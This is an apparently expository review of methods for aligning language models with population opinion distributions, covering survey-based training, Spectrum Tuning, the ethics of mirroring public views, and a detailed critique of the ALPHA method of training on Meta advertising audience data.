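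Spectrum Tuning trains the whole model and needs the widest range of data. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, and many of the tasks are sets of answers from one person. Each training text describes a task and then lists examples in random order, and the model learns only from the outputs. It has to predict the first output from the description alone, so its best prediction matches the distribution of answers in the population. When the examples come from one person, each further example lets the model narrow its prediction towards that person's answers.

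On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) for Google's Gemma 3 12B was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 after ordinary instruction tuning and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. Most of Spectrum Tuning's improvement over instruction tuning therefore comes from avoiding the damage that instruction tuning does. But base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning, which makes the Spectrum-tuned model much easier to use. That model was worse than an instruction-tuned model at general tasks and often ignored requests such as "in five words".

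| Method | Opinion data it needs | What the developer trains |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues; Cao and colleagues | Answer shares by group or country, for hundreds or thousands of questions | The language model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answer shares from several groups, plus 15 to 20 examples from each new group | A small separate network |
| Kambhatla and colleagues | One to ten results from the same survey | A regression |
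| Wu and colleagues | None, only public population statistics | Nothing |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Over 40 datasets, many with repeated answers from individuals | The language model |

### From ticking a box to writing an answer

No national poll asks how bluntly a chatbot should reply to a grieving user, and the weaker results on new questions suggest that training on other subjects only partly makes up for the missing data. If a survey on car-free streets doesn't include reopening them to cars as an answer, the model learns nothing from it about residents who want that. Training a model to match the answers to each question separately also doesn't teach it which opinions go together, the same weakness that Williams and colleagues found in steered models.

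Opinions also change. Cao and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from 2017 to 2022, some given before the pandemic and others after it. Jo limited the extra Pew data to 2016–2019, except for questions about COVID-19, to avoid mixing periods. None of these experiments measured how quickly a trained model's predictions go out of date, but answers about a current government or a new technology could become outdated within months.

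The most serious limit of survey training is that it may not change a model's open answers, because it only adjusts the probability of an answer letter. Jo asked the OpinionQA model eight open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and generated 100 answers to each. Jo found no discernible difference between these and the original model's answers. The model was very small, and Jo judged the answers by reading them for general trends, but this is the most direct test of whether survey training affects open answers.

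Two other studies tested tasks that lie between a survey and an open answer. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate versions of several models on World Values Survey answers from each of ten cultures. Each version then generated text judging whether messages were offensive. If the training had taught cultural values, each version should have been the best of them at judging messages from its own culture. Llama 3.1 8B showed hardly any such pattern, and the instruction-tuned model became slightly worse at the task on average. The base model improved, apparently because it learned to give valid answers more often.

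Adding short stories about social norms to the survey data raised Llama's score from 0.76 to 0.89 on a measure that reaches 1 when each culture's version of the model is the best one for that culture. Unlike a number on a four-point scale, a story shows what a value means in a particular situation.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, found more transfer. They trained models to give the lowest rating to survey statements about one value, such as security, while keeping their other ratings the same. The models then judged personal conflicts posted on Reddit. In one, a writer who had just got out of debt refused to lend a friend a large sum. A model trained to rate security low should be more likely to blame the writer. On average, all three models shifted in the expected direction, but the shifts varied greatly in size, and lowering the ratings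 for conformity never had the expected effect. The researchers set the ratings artificially and the models chose from three verdicts, so the experiment does not show that a population's real answers would shape what a model writes.

Training on survey results is therefore a more reliable way to produce a model that predicts opinions than to produce a pluralistic assistant. The predictions could still improve an assistant's answers, for example by adding the level of support for each view to an Overton-pluralistic answer. If developers want the opinions to shape the writing itself, they first have to turn them into written examples, as PLURAL does.

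### Should a model mirror public opinion?

A model that matches survey answers perfectly will also reproduce the respondents' mistakes and prejudices. The World Values Survey, for instance, asks people which groups they would not want as neighbours, and some name people of another race. Zhao and colleagues warn that their method can align a model with a group's preferences even when those preferences are harmful.

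In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against counting external preferences, which are about what others should have, as opposed to personal preferences, which are about what people want for themselves. If a decision counts external preferences, a person's prospects depend partly on how much other people respect them, and the decision no longer treats everyone as an equal. By this argument, when a family asks for advice on where to live, an assistant should not give hostile answers as often as the public holds hostile views. Factual errors raise a simpler problem. If 15% of a population wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous, an assistant that mirrors the population will mislead roughly one in seven of the people who ask about it.

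The best argument on the other side is that a company that departs from public opinion whenever it considers the public wrong takes on a role similar to that of rulers who supposedly know best. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against such "guardianship" because political choices involve trade-offs between values on which nobody is an acknowledged expert, and because guardians may put their own interests first. The risk is real, since OpinionQA found that feedback training had moved OpenAI's early models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and the public had no say in that.

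However, Dahl's argument supports democracy more than it supports polls, because he thought citizens should have a real chance to learn about an issue before deciding it, whereas a survey records what people say on the spot. Mirroring survey results also leaves the developer with power, because someone still chooses the survey, the questions and the reference population. Jo points out that cross-entropy could train a model towards a normative ideal, such as fairness, just as well as towards the human distribution.

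Much of the conflict disappears when a developer separates forecasting an opinion from giving it as an answer. An assistant can report that 15% of people distrust a vaccine and still say that the vaccine is safe. Wu and colleagues use vaccination to show why forecasts matter, because attitudes differ even when the medical evidence is clear, and people who write public health messages need to know how they differ. A forecast that left out false or prejudiced beliefs would be inaccurate and would hide the problem from those trying to solve it.

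This separation does not settle questions of value, such as whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, on which the majority view differs between countries. A widespread prejudice can count as a reasonable answer under Overton pluralism because enough people agree with it. The developer must then either include it among the defensible views or overrule a large part of the public.

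## Learning opinions from advertising data

Some researchers want to replace ratings and surveys with online companies' records of what people do. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Real, the Better*, proposed aligning models with people's online behaviour at the Chinese search company Baidu. Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, trained models on advertisements and the audiences that saw them, then tested the models on opinion surveys.

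The argument for learning opinions from advertising data starts from psychological research finding that people's behaviour tends to match their attitudes, for example in voting. Nobody had to recruit or pay raters for the ALPHA dataset, which has about 50 million training items, more than 200 times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. New ads appear every day, so a developer could keep updating the data as opinions change.

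### From ads to training items

The ads come from Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook, Instagram and the company's other services. According to Meta's *ad library tools* page, the library includes extra details, such as spending and reach, for ads about social issues, elections or politics and for ads shown in the European Union. The American ads in ALPHA are therefore probably mostly political or issue ads, although many come from companies. One is for a Nissan campaign to raise money for national parks.

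Bhattacharyya and colleagues built and used the dataset in five steps:

1. They removed duplicate and incomplete ads, which left 1,474,367 ads from 122,636 advertisers, and replaced images and videos with written descriptions.
2. They took each ad's audience shares by state, age and sex, and adjusted them using the 2020 census.
3. They ranked the groups by adjusted share and treated the highest-ranked group as the most interested.
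4. They turned the ads into training items for four tasks.
5. They trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models on these items, then tested them on surveys that were not in the training data.

The adjustment in the second step divides a group's share of the audience by its share of the population. California accounted for 16% of the views of one Adobe ad. It has about 11.9% of the American population, so its adjusted figure is 16 ÷ 11.9 = 1.34, or 34% more views than expected from its population.

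None of the four training tasks asks about an opinion:

- **Ad generation:** write an ad for a given audience from keywords, a budget and dates.
- **Audience prediction:** name the sex, age group or state in which an ad does best.
- **Transcreation:** rewrite an ad that did well with one group so that it suits another.
- **Transsuasion:** turn an ad into a similar one that had a bigger budget or reached more of a given group.

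For the main test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues expanded OpinionQA almost tenfold. The new version, OpinionQA-XL, has 14,554 questions from 119 Pew surveys.

### Whether behaviour tracks opinion

Before training any models, Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether groups that see similar ads also hold similar opinions. *Align Via Actions*, an earlier version of the work, explains that two states count as similar in behaviour if they tend to rank high on the same ads, and as similar in opinion if the Wasserstein distance between their survey answers is small. In the published version, the two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.87 across pairs of regions and 0.65 across pairs of age-sex groups.

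The regional figure may rest on very little data. The earlier version, which reported 0.83, compared opinions across four regions, which make only six pairs. With six pairs, an observed correlation of 0.87 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.99. There are more age-sex groups, but neighbouring age groups resemble each other in many ways. Advertisers may aim the same ads at people aged 25–34 and 35–44, who may also share opinions because they grew up at about the same time. This would produce a correlation even if nobody's response to an ad reflected an opinion.

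A correlation between groups also doesn't show that a person's actions reveal their views. Suppose that, of 100 people in one district, 60 support car-free streets and 20 click on a bicycle ad, while of 100 people in another, 40 support them and 10 click. The district with more support has more clicks, yet all 30 people who clicked could oppose car-free streets. Sociologists call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group totals the ecological fallacy. People in the same group often disagree, too. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) found only moderate agreement between survey respondents with similar demographics or ideology, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.4.

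Distributional pluralism requires knowing how a group answers, but not what each individual in it thinks. The correlation does not provide the group's answers, because it measures only how similar two groups are. For example, a developer could know that the South resembles the Midwest without knowing whether Southerners support the death penalty.

### What training on ads changed

The table shows how closely the models matched American public opinion before and after training, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The right-hand columns cover surveys from March to August 2023, after the cutoff dates for the original models' training text.

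| Model | OpinionQA-XL, before | OpinionQA-XL, after | Later surveys, before | Later surveys, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 83.61 | 85.15 | 82.97 | 84.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.93 | 85.16 | 83.65 | 84.89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.18 | 85.76 | 82.97 | 84.72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.08 | 86.65 | 84.92 | 85.16 |

Every model improved, but most gained less than two points, and the largest model gained only 0.24 on the later surveys. The training ads ran until June 2023 and overlap in time with those surveys, so they are not a clean test of forecasting. Scores in the 80s are also less impressive than they sound, because a model that always gives the same answer can score 79 on a question. Steerability also rose, from 79.09 to 81.95 for the 7B model.

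Some models without ad training did better on other tests. CultureNLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement about social norms follows from another, as judged by American or Indian annotators. On the American part, the ad-trained 7B model scored 47.14, while Vicuna-7B, a chat model of the same size, scored 55.72. On the Indian part, the ad-trained model scored 43.92. Vicuna's score is listed as 91.45 in the published table but 56.15 on the ALPHA project page. The lower figure is more plausible and is still higher than the ad-trained model's score.

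Several figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its tables, which are the ones used here. For example, the text puts the 7B model's gain on OpinionQA-XL at 2.25 points, but the scores in the table differ by 1.54. For the 13B model on GlobalOpinionQA, the text reports a rise from 83.75 to 85.61, while the table shows a rise from 84.03 to 87.31. These errors don't reverse the main result, but they make gains of a point or two harder to trust.

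The gains may also have little to do with who saw which ad. Training the 13B model on just 50,000 transsuasion items brought it to 84.82, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement from the full dataset. A model might quickly learn to spread its answers more evenly, which accounted for more than half of the improvement in Jo's experiment with survey training. Or it might become better at expressing what it already knew. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang read group opinions from models' internal activity and matched human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also mixed ordinary chatbot conversations and a second behavioural dataset into the training, so the ads may not account for all of the gains.

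The audience prediction results in *Align Via Actions* add to these doubts. The models did not become much better at this task, though they should have if training had taught them which groups like which ads.

| Share of audiences predicted correctly | Chance | 7B before | 7B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 48% | 59% | 57% | 62% |
| Age group | 14% | 22% | 24% | 19% | 23% |
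| State | 2% | 11% | 6% | 11% | 6% |

After training, the models got better at predicting sex, hardly better at predicting age and worse at predicting state. The comparison slightly favours the original models, because their prompt included five worked examples. Even so, the trained models' predictions of regional audiences seem too poor to explain better predictions of regional opinion.

### Why an ad's audience is not a measure of interest

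ALPHA's central assumption is that the groups with the highest adjusted shares were the most interested. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe these groups as having "engaged" with an ad, but the library lacks engagement data, as NetLab UFRJ's *Threads* assessment notes. Facebook (2021) defines the library's figures as the demographic distribution of the people an ad reached. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), another project that used the library, therefore treats the shares as "audience exposure".

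Advertisers make the first choice about who sees an ad. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues had access to the targeting settings for 81,549 ads from the 2021 German election. Advertisers had restricted 89% of the ads to particular places within Germany and targeted 72% using criteria beyond age, sex and location, such as interests or employers.

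One training item in ALPHA shows how the effects of ad targeting can be mistaken for a group's preferences. It pairs two DoorDash ads about fighting hunger, one for a sushi restaurant in Miami and the other for an Asian restaurant in San Francisco. The prompt describes the Miami ad as doing badly with people aged 25–34 and asks for a version that suits their "preferences and cultural nuances". The correct answer is the San Francisco ad. However, the two audiences may have differed in age only because the ads ran in different cities.

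The platform then decides which of the eligible users see the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to choose between competing ads:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Users' interest therefore affects who sees the ad, but only through this prediction, and price also plays a part.

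Audits have measured both influences by buying ads and checking who was shown them. In *Discrimination through optimization* (Muhammad Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), identical ads with identical targeting reached audiences that were more than 55% male on a very low budget and less than 45% male on a high one. The researchers also made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. The audiences still differed according to the hidden image, and viewers could not have caused this because they could not see it.

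Ad delivery can even favor the groups least interested in an ad. *Sampling Sexual and Gender Minority Youth With UnACoRN* describes a campaign on Meta's platforms to recruit people aged 15 to 29 for a survey. Under-18s clicked on 0.87% of the ads they saw, compared with 2.87% of those aged 18 to 24 and 3.59% of those aged 25 and over. Yet Meta spent more of the budget on under-18s, because each of their clicks cost less. ALPHA's method could therefore have ranked under-18s as the most interested group, even though they were the least likely to click.

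The best evidence for ALPHA comes from political ads. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) targeted ads equally at registered Democrats and Republicans. Facebook delivered Democratic campaigns' ads to audiences that were over 65% Democrats, and Republican campaigns' ads to audiences that were under 40% Democrats. Audience shares can therefore contain information about political views. But the skew remained when users saw a neutral ad and only Facebook's software could detect the campaign material behind it. A model trained on these audiences therefore learns partly from another model's predictions of what people will like, a weakness that ALPHA shares with synthetic preference data.

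### People the data misses

The census adjustment assumes that every group would see ads in proportion to its size if all groups were equally interested. Suppose people over 65 are 20% of a state's residents but see only 10% of all the ads Meta shows there, because they use its services less. An ad delivered at random would give them an adjusted figure of 0.5, and ALPHA would count them as uninterested.

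Each group's share of all ads shown would be a better baseline. Meta calculates a figure like this for housing, job and credit ads, and adjusts its bids to bring the audience closer to it. The system began with a legal settlement over housing discrimination. Because of these adjustments, the audiences of those ads are even weaker evidence of interest.

No adjustment can recover the views of people who don't use the platform, and some users are missing from the statistics. In *Into the Unknown*, a study of Google ads for a state agency that supports small businesses, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out that Google can't assign a sex to every user. They cite evidence that these "unknown" users are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Meta's ad library also has no breakdown by religion, education or ethnicity, so it can't directly supply the opinions of many groups that rater pools leave out.

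People who scroll past an ad have not agreed to help train a language model, whereas PRISM's participants agreed to take part and were paid. The dataset contains only group totals, with no names or addresses, which greatly reduces the risk to individuals. The profiling behind those totals is harder to defend, because Facebook often acquired the attributes it used for targeting without users' explicit consent or knowledge, according to *Ad Delivery Algorithms*. Two of the four tasks also teach a model to tailor persuasion to a demographic group. Bhattacharyya and colleagues plan to prohibit the dataset's use for political campaigning, but a model trained on these tasks would still have that skill.

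### Separating interest from targeting

An experiment could test the central assumption by choosing each ad's audience at random instead of letting the advertiser or the platform choose it. Researchers would pick ads from opposing sides of several issues, and Meta would show each ad to a random sample of users in every state, age group and sex. Meta would record whether each user clicked, shared or hid the ad, and ask all of them a survey question about the issue. Comparing reactions across groups would measure interest, and comparing each user's reaction with their survey answer would show whether reactions reveal individual opinions. The survey is needed because clicks can be a poor sign of interest. *Facebook Recruitment Using Zip Codes to Improve Diversity in Health Research* found that one type of ad placement brought cheap clicks from many people who were not interested in the study.

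The researchers would then train one model on the reactions from random delivery and another on the ordinary audience shares of the same ads. They would test both on unseen surveys. If the model trained on random delivery did much better, that would mean targeting and delivery had been obscuring people's opinions.

Meta already has some of the tools needed for this experiment. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler et al., 2025) describes "Lift" tests, which randomly divide users into a group that may see an ad and a group that may not, and sometimes include a survey. The two groups were well matched across 3,204 of these tests. But Meta's software still selects who sees the ad within the first group, so the experiment would have to disable that selection.

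Outsiders could run an easier check without Meta's help by training a model on the same ads with the audience labels randomly shuffled, so that an ad seen mostly by older Texans might carry the label of young women in Oregon. If this model's OpinionQA-XL score rose as much as ALPHA's did, the improvement could not have come from learning who saw which ad.
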